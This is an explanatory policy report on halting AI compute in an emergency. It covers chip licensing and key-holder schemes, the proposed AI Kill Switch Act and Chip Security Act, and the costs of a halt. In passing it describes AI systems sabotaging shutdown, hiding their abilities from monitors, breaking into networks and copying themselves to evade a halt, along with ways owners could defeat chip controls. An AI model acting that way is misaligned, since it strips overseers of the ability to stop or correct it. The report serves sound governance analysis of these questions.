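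ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, protects the master key through public ceremonies, normally four times a year. It keeps the key in hardware security modules at two sites, in California and Virginia. Each site has seven outside volunteers from various countries, and at least three must take part to activate a module. Participants follow a published script, and ICANN streams each ceremony online. Another seven volunteers hold what is needed to recover the key from a backup, and five of them must take part.

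In February 2020, a faulty safe delayed ICANN's key ceremony by several days. In April, pandemic travel restrictions kept most of the volunteers away, so some sent their physical keys ahead and followed remotely. ICANN used that ceremony to produce nine months of signatures instead of the usual three, in case later ceremonies were disrupted too. A licensing authority could also issue nine months of licences before an expected disruption if they didn't depend on fresh nonces, but it would then have to wait six months longer to halt the chips.

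The ceremony's pace would not suit AI chip licensing. The master key signs only a few other keys, and one of those does the everyday signing of the root zone. An AI licensing authority might copy this by having a quorum meet every month to approve a temporary key, which a server would use to sign licences. But the security blocks in Petrie's 2025 design have no clock, so they couldn't detect that the temporary key had expired. Someone who stole the server's key could go on using it, and the quorum could not stop the chips by refusing to approve a new one. For those blocks, it is safer to split the licence-signing key itself, with each holder's machine contributing to every signature.

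Each share would need its own hardware security module. Modules from one supplier would be easier to maintain, but a single flaw might expose or freeze all of them. Each holder would also need a backup. In most threshold schemes, the surviving holders can issue new shares of the same key if at least *k* shares remain. A 6-of-9 authority should therefore replace the first lost share immediately, because losing three more would permanently disable chips with a fixed public key.

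Regular signing ceremonies also serve as drills, since they test the people and equipment every few months. An authority whose machines sign automatically would have to schedule separate drills. It could withhold licences from a few hundred volunteered chips and time how long the last one took to stop, which would also provide the first measurement of how long a halt takes. The key holders could then practise issuing licences again.

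### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

Congress is considering a bill on who should be able to order a shutdown of AI models, though not of chips. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House on 23 July as H.R. 9917. It would bind companies that operate large AI systems and offer them to others, but would not require a lock in any chip. The details below come from the text published by Lieu's office, dated 13 July.

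The bill would cover a system only if the computing used to develop it cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the system in the previous calendar year. A company that offers its system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt. Read literally, the revenue test leaves out a new model in the year of its release, because it had no revenue the year before. The Department of Homeland Security could correct this, since the bill requires it to update the definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

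Covered companies would have to maintain the ability to stop a model from producing output, cut off its users and shut it down. The secretary of homeland security would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and would have to consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. After determining that a "covered incident" had occurred, the secretary could order a response in proportion to it. These events count:

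- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

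The bill permits orders only after an incident has occurred, a narrower power than its supporters' descriptions suggest. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes orders against a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text mentions "credible risk" only among the factors officials should consider when they write rules for graduated responses. However, the bill defines loss of control broadly, so officials might not have to wait for anyone to be hurt.

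A company under an order would have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. The department would then check, by inspection if necessary. After notice and an opportunity for a hearing, it could fine a company up to $2 million a day for breaking the rules and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. At the higher rate, fines would reach $500 million after 25 days, which equals the minimum annual revenue for a system to be covered.

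The bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", where developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour. This makes sense for a laboratory exercise, but the exclusion might also cover the breach that prompted the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) pointed out that the Hugging Face breach began in an internal OpenAI test and involved an unreleased model. The department could argue that the agents had left the test once they broke into another company, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, but the bill has no such definition for "other structured testing". The unreleased model might also fall outside the bill because OpenAI had not made it available to anyone else.

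### The case against the bill, and its progress

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, gave the main objections in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*. He thought the government was very unlikely to be able to act fast enough to stop a cyber intrusion, and far more likely to misuse the power or create unforeseen problems. He also argued that companies might settle for the legal minimum instead of competing on safety, and that American developers would carry a burden their Chinese competitors would not. The article also mentions a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch", which was abandoned partly because of fears that it would threaten free speech and create a single point of failure.

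Thierer's doubt about speed is reasonable, because the bill sets no deadline for the secretary's determination. The risk of a single point of failure is a stronger objection to chip licences than to this bill, because the bill would let each company keep its own controls. Either could be misused, but officials can already get a model withdrawn without the bill, as the June export controls showed. Lieu's office called that use of export law awkward. A defined procedure with a right of appeal could restrain officials better than improvised trade measures, provided they used it instead of those measures.

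TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) warned that ordered shutdowns could also disrupt customers' businesses. The bill partly addresses this by directing officials to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether companies should be able to move dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version of the model.

Broadband Breakfast reported that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu wanted a vote before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If the bill has not passed by then, it will lapse and someone will have to reintroduce it. Lieu will have more influence in the new House, where Democrats will hold the majority and have elected him caucus chair. But the law firm Crowell & Moring cautioned in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) that divided government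 makes the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain.

The firm also described a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary could act against an unreleased model and would not have to wait for an incident. According to Lau and colleagues, Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the bill and may proceed without her Republican co-author.

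### Deciding within hours

An emergency authority would probably have to act before it knew exactly what had happened. Hugging Face announced in July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but OpenAI did not disclose until the following week that its models were responsible. Until then, an outside official might have known about the agent but not whose chips were running it. The official would have had to choose between waiting and stopping many machines that had no part in the attack.

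Useful evidence would include logs from the victim, the developer's records and attestation reports showing which chips were running, but none of these is conclusive. The developer has an interest in playing down the danger, an AI system that had taken over a network could alter the logs, and an attestation report identifies a chip's firmware, not the model's intentions. An enemy might also fake an incident to provoke a halt. Key holders would therefore need agreed standards of evidence and on-call technical staff who work for neither the developer nor its competitors.

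A reserve of licences could give officials time to check an alarm before any chip stopped. If every chip held three days of spare licences, duty officers at any four of the nine holders could switch off their signing machines on the basis of a credible report, and a larger panel could examine the evidence before the reserves ran out. If the alarm was false, the holders could resume signing and let owners rebuild their reserves. The first decision would then be easy to reverse, unlike an off command. But a dangerous system could also keep running for those three days, so the officers would have to ask its developer to stop it immediately, or have the power cut if they knew where it was running.

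The procedure would depend on the holders keeping their promises, because the cryptography could not force four unwilling holders to start signing again even if the panel rejected the alarm. Their agreement would need penalties for an unjustified refusal, or a way to transfer a holder's share to someone else.

### Appeals and restarting

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company would have 48 hours after receiving an order to ask the secretary to reconsider it, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The secretary would have five days to reply, and silence would count as a rejection. A company that petitioned at the last moment could therefore be shut down for a week before the department answered. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, to review the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court and offers no compensation for a mistaken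 order.

That timetable would be too slow for chips with three days of spare licences. An appeal would have to succeed within those three days to prevent a wrongful halt, and after that it could only shorten one. The bill gives the right to appeal to the company under the order, but a general halt would also affect thousands of owners with no connection to the dangerous system, and they would need that right too. They would also need a quick way to show what their machines were running and to obtain licences for those machines alone. The harm from a wrongful halt would depend largely on how many owners could do so in time.

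The bill sets no end date for a halt order and no test for lifting one. If licences need six of nine signatures, the four holders who began a halt by refusing to sign could also prolong it indefinitely. An agreement could require them to resume signing after, say, 14 days unless a majority voted to extend the halt. The authority would also want evidence that the danger had passed, such as proof that the developer had deleted or secured every known copy of the model.

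Restarting the chips would take time even after everyone agreed to it. In Petrie's 2025 design, a chip that has lost power needs a new licence for every security block, so a million chips with 1,000 blocks each would need a billion signed licences. Petrie assumed two licences per block per day, and a service built for that rate would take 12 hours to issue a billion. The authority would therefore have to decide beforehand whose chips to restart first.

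## Choosing which chips to halt, and what else stops

An authority that refused every licence could halt a dangerous system without knowing where it was running, but would also stop all the harmless work on licensed chips. A narrower halt would spare most of that work, but the authority would have to know which licences to refuse, and the system might move to chips that still had licences.

### From one chip to all of them

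The table compares seven possible targets under Petrie's two designs. A cluster is a group of chips wired together to work on the same job.

| Target | What the authority must know | Firmware design (2024) | Security blocks (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chip | Its identity number | Yes | Only with proof of identity |
| Manufacturing batch | Which chips are in it | Yes | Yes, if the batch has its own key |
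| Cluster | Which chips work together | Only with a reliable list | Only with a reliable list and proof of identity |
| Operator | Which chips it holds | Yes, with a current register | Only with a current register and proof of identity |
| Country | Where each chip is | Only with location checks | Only with location checks and proof of identity |
| Chip model | Which chips are of that model | Yes | Yes, if the model has its own key |
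| Every licensed chip | Nothing about individual chips | Yes | Yes |

The firmware design makes it easy to halt particular chips because each licence applies to only one. Petrie noted that if an inspector found chips missing from a data centre, the regulator could refuse licences for those chips alone. Halting a larger group only requires a longer list of identity numbers, but keeping the list accurate is hard because owners sell, move and rewire their chips.

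It is harder to halt particular chips with the security blocks. In the main design described in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, a nonce is only a random number and the block has no secret to sign it with, so the authority can't tell which chip produced it. An operator under a halt could pass its nonces to a friendly company, which would submit them as its own and send back the licences. Limiting each company to the number of licences its registered chips need would help, though a company with idle chips could still give away the licences those chips don't need.

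Petrie's alternative block would solve this. It builds each nonce from its own identity number and a counter, so a licence for one block would not work in any other. The chip could also sign its nonces with an identity key. An owner who extracted that key could disguise one chip as another, but a halt of every chip would still stop the disguised chip.

Clusters are hard to identify under either design. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* explains that a server's main processor can detect only its own connections, and a network switch can detect only the devices plugged into it. Management software can show the whole layout, but the operator controls that software. The layout also changes as technicians replace faulty parts.

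Halting all of an operator's chips can be too broad when the operator is a cloud company with thousands of customers. The company knows which chips a suspect customer is renting, but it can move the customer's job to other chips in minutes, while a chip's licence may not expire for days. A halt aimed at one customer would need the company to keep the job on the same chips.

### Why a chip can't pick out the dangerous job

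Training a model to design medicines takes much the same arithmetic as training one to design toxins. A finished model uses the same circuits whether it is repairing a program or breaking into a network. The danger depends on what the model can do and how someone uses it, which the chip can't detect. Petrie avoided this problem in his firmware design by having the licence enable or disable the whole chip.

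Researchers have looked for ways to recognise broad types of work that chips are doing. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms*, signs of frontier training include the number of accelerators in use, steady operation near full speed and particular patterns of communication between chips. An operator could disguise these signs by adding irrelevant calculations or dividing the job among several data centres. Even a perfect classifier would only separate training from other work, and most training is harmless.

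A chip could instead run only approved work. *Embedded Off-Switches* suggests future research on licences that permit only specific model weights or workloads. Such licences would let an authority withdraw approval from one model while others kept running on the same chips. But approving a set of weights does not limit what users ask the model to do, and developers would need new approval whenever they changed the weights, which they do constantly during training.

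### Slowing chips or limiting how many work together

An authority could also slow chips down instead of halting them. At 1 per cent of normal speed, the 116-day training run described earlier would take about 32 years, and a trained model would need nearly 17 minutes to give an answer that normally takes ten seconds. An operator with enough chips could run more copies of the model to match its earlier output, but each answer would still be slow. The slowdown would therefore hinder a fast cyberattack more than a task that can wait.

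RAND's 2024 paper on hardware-enabled governance proposed a different limit, called a "fixed set". The manufacturer would group chips into pods. Chips in the same pod could exchange data quickly with each other, but only slowly with anything outside it. Operators could still use each pod, but would struggle to combine many pods into a large training cluster.

A rough calculation suggests that limiting chips to small pods with slow outside links would seriously hinder training a large model but have almost no effect on running one. Suppose several pods train a model with a trillion weights by working on different examples and regularly averaging their corrections to the weights. At two bytes per correction, each pod has to send about 2 terabytes per round. That takes about four and a half hours over a link limited to 1 gigabit a second, so 100,000 rounds would take about 50 years. Once trained,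 the same model would occupy 1 terabyte at one byte per weight. A pod of sixteen H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each could hold all of it, and would need the outside link only for users' questions and the model's answers.

The fixed set also has weaknesses. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* warns that an attacker who compromised a few devices could use them as bridges to carry the averaged corrections between pods, which would be much easier than unlocking every chip. Newer training methods that exchange less data would also weaken the limit, and a pod's fixed membership makes broken chips harder to replace.

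Another version sets an adjustable cap on how many chips can work together. Each chip checks the cap periodically and restricts its communication with other chips if an authority has lowered it. In an emergency, an authority could lower the cap to break up large training clusters while letting small jobs continue. An owner might block the change, as with an off command, so the cap would have to fall automatically unless the authority kept renewing it.

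Designers could also limit individual chip functions. A limit on data moving between chips would mainly hinder large training runs, though it would also affect the use of models too big for a single chip. A limit on data moving to and from memory would hinder both training and use, since a model repeatedly reads its weights from memory as it writes an answer. None of these measures singles out a dangerous model of ordinary size, so stopping such a model still means stopping whole chips.

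### What shares the hardware

In its 2025 statement against kill switches, Nvidia listed systems that use its processors: CT and MRI scanners, DNA sequencers, air-traffic radar tracking, city traffic management, self-driving cars, supercomputers, television broadcasting, casino machines and game consoles. The list covers all of Nvidia's GPUs, which makes remote disablement sound like a threat to hospitals and airports. CNAS (2024), however, recommended operating licences mainly for the specialised data-centre chips subject to US export controls.

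Nvidia did not say which product each system uses, but most of the list probably falls outside that category. Game consoles and cars use small chips made for those purposes. Scanners, casino machines and broadcasting equipment generally use workstation cards or compact modules. Supercomputers are the clearest exception, because many of them run work such as weather forecasting on the same accelerators that AI companies use. Laboratories also often analyse DNA sequences on data-centre accelerators. Radar and traffic systems could be in the category or outside it, depending on whether their software runs in a data centre or on site.

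A rule limited to data-centre accelerators could therefore exempt most of the devices Nvidia named, but it would not protect the remote services they use. A scanner with its own processor would keep producing images, for example, but the hospital would lose any analysis done by a cloud-based model. The exemption would also leave a gap in the halt. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* reports that some customers have bought large numbers of gaming GPUs and connected them for AI training, against Nvidia's terms of service.

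People who defend computer networks could be among the worst affected. They may use AI models to search activity logs, trace intruders or write software fixes, often on rented data-centre accelerators. If the emergency were an AI system breaking into company networks, a general halt would take these tools away while any copy of the attacker on chips outside the licensing system kept working. The authority could keep licensing the defenders' chips, but only if it had identified them beforehand. The defenders might also depend on the model the authority was trying to stop.

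*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* reports that data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced as of 2023, and infers that rules aimed at them could have little effect on other activities. The figure is a good reason to exempt other processors, but a poor measure of the damage from a halt, because most chips are tiny parts in everyday products and the few that serve AI companies support services used by millions of people.

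### Putting a price on a broad halt

Revenue gives a rough idea of how much service a halt would interrupt. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), or about $137 million a day. Anthropic reported about $17 billion for the third quarter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), or about $185 million a day. Together they earn about $320 million a day, so a two-week halt would interrupt about $4.5 billion of service.

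These figures are unaudited, and the two companies count revenue differently. Reports in late September had put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $70 billion, or about $190 million a day. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) attributed the error to investors who had added 70 per cent growth to an earlier estimate of $40 billion. An unnamed source cited in Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026) said instead that the higher number included gross revenue from partnerships.

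Annualised revenue is usually extrapolated from a single month. OpenAI's reported revenue for the whole third quarter was $10 billion, or only $109 million a day. The estimate also goes out of date quickly. Anthropic's share prospectus showed revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*), or about $90 million a day, half the rate of the following quarter.

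The $320 million is a minimum estimate of the interrupted service's value, since customers presumably think the service is worth at least what they pay. The developers might lose less, because many customers pay by the month. But the figure leaves out other AI companies, scientific computing and the losses of businesses that could not work without the service.

An outage in July 2024 shows how large those further losses can be. A faulty update from the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. That was less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), but many belonged to organisations that run critical services. Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024) reported an estimate by the insurer Parametrix that the outage disrupted a quarter of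 the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, including every airline on the list.

Parametrix estimated in *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) that the CrowdStrike outage cost those companies $5.4 billion, excluding Microsoft, and that insurance would cover only 10 to 20 per cent. That loss equals about 17 days of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue. Delta's chief executive put his airline's cost at $500 million, according to CRN's *CrowdStrike Says 99 Percent Of Windows Sensors Now Online*.

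*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) measured the effects on hospitals more directly. The researchers scanned hospitals' internet services before, during and after the outage, and detected disruption at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals. Of the 1,098 services affected, 239 dealt directly with patient care, including systems for viewing medical scans and monitoring unborn babies. Most hospital services recovered within six hours, but 7.8 per cent were down for more than 48 hours. The internet scans could not show whether any patient was harmed.

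Full recovery took longer because technicians needed direct access to each machine. CrowdStrike said more than 97 per cent of its Windows sensors were back online by the Wednesday evening after the Friday update, according to CBS News. Chips halted by expired licences would be easier to revive, since the authority could send new licences over a working network. Their owners could also have days of warning, while CrowdStrike's customers had none. But the authority might keep the chips off for weeks, and an AI service may have no backup that runs on other hardware.

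### Restarting, and halting in stages

A halt need not destroy much of a training run's work if operators save its progress regularly. Suppose they save a copy of a 25,000-chip run every hour. A sudden stop would lose half an hour's work on average, or 12,500 chip-hours. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that is $25,000, while leaving the same chips idle would cost $1.2 million a day. However, chips with security blocks might produce errors before they stop, making the latest copy unsound, so operators might have to go back to an earlier copy and check it.

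When the halt ends, the licensing service and the people defending it should come back first, followed by emergency and medical services. Large training runs can wait longest, because a delay harms few people outside the company and the danger may have come from one of them. Hospitals' urgent services should come back before their other services. In the CrowdStrike outage, only about a fifth of the affected hospital services dealt directly with patients, and more than half were irrelevant to care or impossible to identify. Because licences apply to chips rather than services, hospitals and their cloud suppliers would need to put urgent services on separate chips before any emergency.

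The electricity grid also limits how fast the chips can restart. A million H100s can draw about 700 megawatts, excluding cooling and other equipment, so grid operators would want them to come back online gradually.

Halting chips in stages could avoid much of this disruption. An authority might begin with the suspect cluster, extend the halt to all of the operator's chips if that failed, and stop all licensed chips only as a last resort. If the first stage worked, nearly everyone else would be unaffected. But going through all three stages in sequence would take longer than stopping every chip at once. With daily licences and no reserves, it would take up to 72 hours instead of 24. With three spare licences per chip, it would take up to 12 days instead of four.

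That is plenty of time for a dangerous system to move. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, someone could copy the trillion-weight model described above to another location in about 13 minutes, and it would need only 16 chips to run there. Staging is therefore safer when a developer has lost control of one training run than when the system can already copy itself or an operator is willing to hide it.

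If chips hold spare licences, the authority could reduce the damage without adding delay. It could stop all renewals at once, then resume them for hospitals, network defenders and other urgent users before their reserves ran out. Those users' chips would keep running, and everyone else's would stop on the original schedule. With three days of reserves, the authority would have three days to decide whom to exempt, so it would need most of the list in advance. It would also have to watch the exempt chips closely, because they would be the obvious place to hide a copy of the model.

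## Getting chipmakers to build it

An authority can halt only chips whose designers have built in a licence check. Nvidia's data-centre chips run only firmware that Nvidia has signed, so neither a regulator nor a customer can add the check without its help. The company has publicly refused to build kill switches. Governments that wanted an emergency stop would have to give Nvidia an incentive to add the check or require it by law.

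### What Nvidia refused to build

Nvidia published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* on 5 August 2025, days after China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged backdoors in its chips. Nvidia said that its GPUs have no kill switches or backdoors and should not have them. It was responding to proposals for "built-in controls that can remotely disable GPUs without user knowledge and consent".

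Under an open licensing scheme, buyers would know about the control and agree to it, so part of Nvidia's case would not apply. The company wrote that there is no such thing as a good secret backdoor, and that the law requires companies to fix vulnerabilities, not create them. It cited Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws that governments and industry moved quickly to fix after researchers discovered them. These are sound reasons not to hide a way into a chip, but they leave open whether a company could publish a licence check, let outsiders test it and put it in the sales contract.

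Nvidia's other arguments do apply to an open scheme. It objected to any single control that could shut down a system, and a licensing service would be such a control even if it were public. It also warned that kill switches would damage trust in American technology. The government never hid the existence of the wiretap in Clipper, a 1990s encryption chip, but according to Nvidia, the existence of such access still undermined users' confidence. Clipper's limited adoption suggests that disclosure alone may not win over buyers.

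Nvidia distinguished optional software that the user controls from a control fixed in the hardware. It accepts features that let people find a lost phone or erase it remotely, and it supplies its own customers with tools for monitoring chips and fixing bugs. It compared a hardware kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake, in case the dealer decides the owner shouldn't be driving.

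A car buyer might object to the remote control even after reading about it in the contract, so the comparison works against open licensing too. It fits less well on who decides, because under most proposals a public authority would order the halt, and governments already take dangerous drivers off the road. But they do so one driver at a time, and a general halt would be like stopping everyone's car because one driver was dangerous.

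Some designs fit neither of Nvidia's categories. The firmware licence that Petrie proposed in 2024 would be software that the manufacturer could remove with a later update, but owners could not opt out of it. A company could also hold the licence keys for its own chips. The user would then control the hardware lock, so the parking-brake objection would not apply. Such a lock might help a developer that had lost control of its own model, but an authority couldn't use it against an owner who refused to stop.

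### The risk to foreign sales

The main commercial objection predates Nvidia's post. Castro raised it in 2024 for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, a response to the CNAS and RAND papers. He argued that locks would raise chipmakers' costs without benefiting customers, and that users in the United States and abroad would fear that the US government could shut down their computers. He said sales would then move to foreign competitors, leaving American companies with less to spend on research.

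Castro gave no estimate of the cost. Building the lock is probably the smaller part of it, since a firmware check needs no extra circuits and Petrie's security blocks would take up little of the chip. Losing customers' trust could cost far more. If a company sold $50 billion of chips abroad each year and 5 per cent of that business went elsewhere, it would lose $2.5 billion a year in revenue. The actual share would depend on whether competitors could offer comparable chips without a lock.

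Castro also made a fairness argument that doesn't depend on prices. American officials had worried that China might remotely access or disable connected cars on US roads and cranes in US ports, and he expected other countries to see American off-switches the same way. He thought even close allies would find them hard to accept. Sharing the licensing keys among several governments would answer part of this objection, but foreign buyers might still suspect that Washington could order an American chipmaker to change the firmware.

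He was less troubled by RAND's "fixed set" proposal, which would limit how many chips can exchange data at full speed. He called it much narrower and significantly less controversial. A fixed set limits what buyers can assemble but doesn't give outsiders ongoing control over their machines.

### When a lock could open markets

Export controls could make it profitable for chipmakers to build in a lock. RAND's 2024 paper looked for safeguards that would let them sell to some buyers whom the rules exclude. The opening section of the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), a bill to help detect smuggled chips, similarly suggests that security mechanisms could make export controls more flexible, so that more foreign partners could receive larger shipments with less delay.

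The reward exists only if the government would otherwise refuse the sale. A company that can get approval for ordinary chips has little reason to offer ones with an off-switch. Lau and colleagues reported that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, and there is no public evidence that any of them had an off-switch. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia said it had since halted shipments of its H200 chip to China.

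A chipmaker could also put the lock only on the chips it sold under such an arrangement. American developers need no export licence for chips they use in the United States, so they would keep buying chips without the lock. Export sales might therefore pay for the lock's development and allow it to be tested in use, but the emergency stop would not cover many of the chips most likely to run a dangerous new model.

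The first company to add a lock would also risk losing customers to competitors that had not. A law covering every American chip designer would remove the risk of losing customers to American competitors, but not to foreign ones.

### How Nvidia locates a chip

Nvidia has built a less intrusive feature that checks where its chips are. In December 2025 TRT World reported that the company had demonstrated it privately and would offer it as an optional software update. Customers install a software agent that collects measurements from their GPUs. The feature uses the chips' confidential-computing functions and the round-trip time of messages to Nvidia's servers. It was due first on Blackwell chips, which have better attestation than the older Hopper and Ampere generations, and Nvidia was exploring ways to support those too.

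Timing can reveal location because no signal travels faster than light. In optical fibre, a signal covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. It has to go out and back, so each millisecond of the round trip allows for at most 100 kilometres of distance:

maximum distance in kilometres = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply within 10 milliseconds of contacting it, the chip must be within about 1,000 kilometres, or 1,500 if the signal went by radio, which rules out mainland China. The chip is probably much closer, since cables don't run in straight lines and network equipment adds delay.

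A slow reply is harder to interpret. If it takes 60 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 6,000 kilometres away, or close to the server on a congested network. An owner can also delay the reply deliberately, but can't make it arrive sooner than the distance allows. The test can therefore confirm that a chip is near a server, but can't prove that it has gone somewhere else. An authority that relied on the test would have to treat each chip as missing until it passed.

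The timing is useful only if the reply comes from the right chip. Otherwise, an owner could leave an ordinary computer in Singapore to answer for a chip in another country. Attestation can prevent this, because only the real chip can sign the server's nonce. If the computer in Singapore has to forward the nonce to the real chip, the extra journey delays the reply. Every millisecond the chip spends signing adds 100 kilometres to its possible distance from the server. An owner who extracted the chip's key could defeat the test by signing the replies on a computer near the server.

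### From an option to a condition of partnership

Jacobs's *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* describes the service Nvidia then released. A software agent sends data to Nvidia's cloud, where operators can see each GPU's location, workload and power use, and get early warning of overheating. The service also checks that servers are running the same drivers and settings. Nvidia stressed that the software can't disable GPUs or change their behaviour remotely. Customers install and manage it themselves, and anyone can inspect its code.

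This was consistent with the company's August statement, because the software was optional and customers controlled it. It was also weak protection against smuggling because, as Jacobs pointed out, operators could decline to take part, and those with smuggled chips would have the most reason to.

Tom's Hardware reported that by November 2026, official Nvidia partners had to join the company's tracking system, Fleet Intelligence, and provide 51 per cent of their services to clients outside China. From the end of that month, foreign cloud companies also had to prove where their chips were.

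Nvidia had legal reasons to tighten its terms. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in data centres abroad. Nvidia had also been warning customers that a pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, could put both at legal risk. Tom's Hardware could not tell whether the company had planned the new terms earlier or was reacting to scrutiny. Nvidia used its commercial position to impose a control that customers could refuse a year earlier, without changing the chips or waiting for Congress. It could introduce a licence check in the same way.

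### What is still missing for a stop

Fleet Intelligence could supply the record of chips' locations that an authority would need to halt the chips of one operator or one country. Regular reporting would also give customers and Nvidia practice at exchanging data about every chip. But the chips keep running if the reports stop, although a partner that removes the agent may lose its status.

To turn monitoring into an emergency stop, Nvidia would have to put a licence check in the chips' firmware, where owners can't uninstall it, and somebody would have to run the licensing service. The scheme would also have to cover chips in the United States and chips owned by companies that have no partnership with Nvidia to lose.

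A general halt doesn't require location data, so better location checks would mainly help to limit a halt to chips in particular places.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on 8 May 2025. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) followed a week later. Its original sponsors included Ted Lieu, who later introduced the AI Kill Switch Act.

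The U.S. Senate text has two stages. Within 180 days of enactment, the secretary of commerce would have to require location verification on advanced AI chips, and on computers containing them, before anyone exported them or transferred them within a foreign country. Companies with export licences would have to report credible information that a chip had moved to the wrong place, reached the wrong user or been tampered with. The secretary could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and user.

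The second stage comes closer to an off-switch. Within a year of enactment, the secretary, in coordination with the secretary of defense, would have to assess further mechanisms, including ways to verify what work a chip is doing and "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. Slowing or disabling a chip would presumably count as modifying its functionality. The officials would have to consider each method's cost, its effect on performance and any vulnerabilities it might introduce, and estimate how much an attacker would spend to defeat it on a large scale.

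If the secretary judged a mechanism appropriate, the bill would oblige the department to require it on exports within two years of the assessment. The 2025 text orders a study and would let the department act on the result without another vote in Congress, but it neither requires nor excludes remote disabling. Sen. Tom Cotton's office also presented the other mechanisms as something to study first and require over the following years.

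An emergency stop would go beyond the clause on illicit chips, because it has to work on chips that people own lawfully. The secretary might justify one under a broader clause, which allows mechanisms that serve any national security or foreign policy objective the secretary considers appropriate. But the requirement would apply only to exports, so chips sold to American data centres would not need locks. If the text became law in January 2027, the first required locks might not arrive until January 2030.

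Mandatory location checks have drawn their own security objection. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, they could compromise the systems that the chips power, including those of allied countries. Any software that reports to an outside server does give intruders another target. But if the chips had no remote off-switch, intruders who broke into that server could not use it to order a mass shutdown. The Senate text requires officials to study the vulnerabilities of the later mechanisms, but not those of the location checks.

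### How the wording changed

The bill's House supporters soon considered methods that need no change to the chip. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a replacement text drafted in July, defined "chip security mechanism" to include regular audits at the buyer's site and regular certificates from an American company confirming that it still controlled all its chips.

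The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a replacement text of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy. Under its main provisions, the Commerce Department would require location verification and study further safeguards, and chipmakers would report credible information about diverted chips, according to Asianet Newsable, which cited a release from the House select committee on China.

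In June 2026 Representative Bill Huizenga, the bill's lead sponsor in the House, offered another version as an amendment to a larger bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) provides that nothing in it is to be read as directing the secretary to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.

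| | Senate bill, May 2025 | Huizenga's amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| What exporters must provide | Location verification | A reliable way to check for illegal diversion, which could be an audit |
| Chips covered | Advanced chips going abroad | Chips for AI data centres going abroad |
| Study of ways to modify smuggled chips | Yes | Not among the listed topics |
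| Later mechanisms | The secretary must require any that seem appropriate | The secretary may require any that seem appropriate |
| Remote disabling | Neither requires nor excludes it | Does not direct the secretary to require it |
| Waiver to protect US competitiveness | No | Yes, on certain conditions |

The clause on kill switches limits what the amendment instructs the secretary to do, but doesn't prohibit chipmakers from building an off-switch. The amendment also leaves the government's other export-control powers intact, so the secretary might try to use those to require remote disabling. Chipmakers could object that Congress had shown it did not want such a requirement.

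Neither text supports CyberScoop's description of the Act as a mandate for kill switches. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's claim that the bill explicitly forbids them is also too strong for either version.

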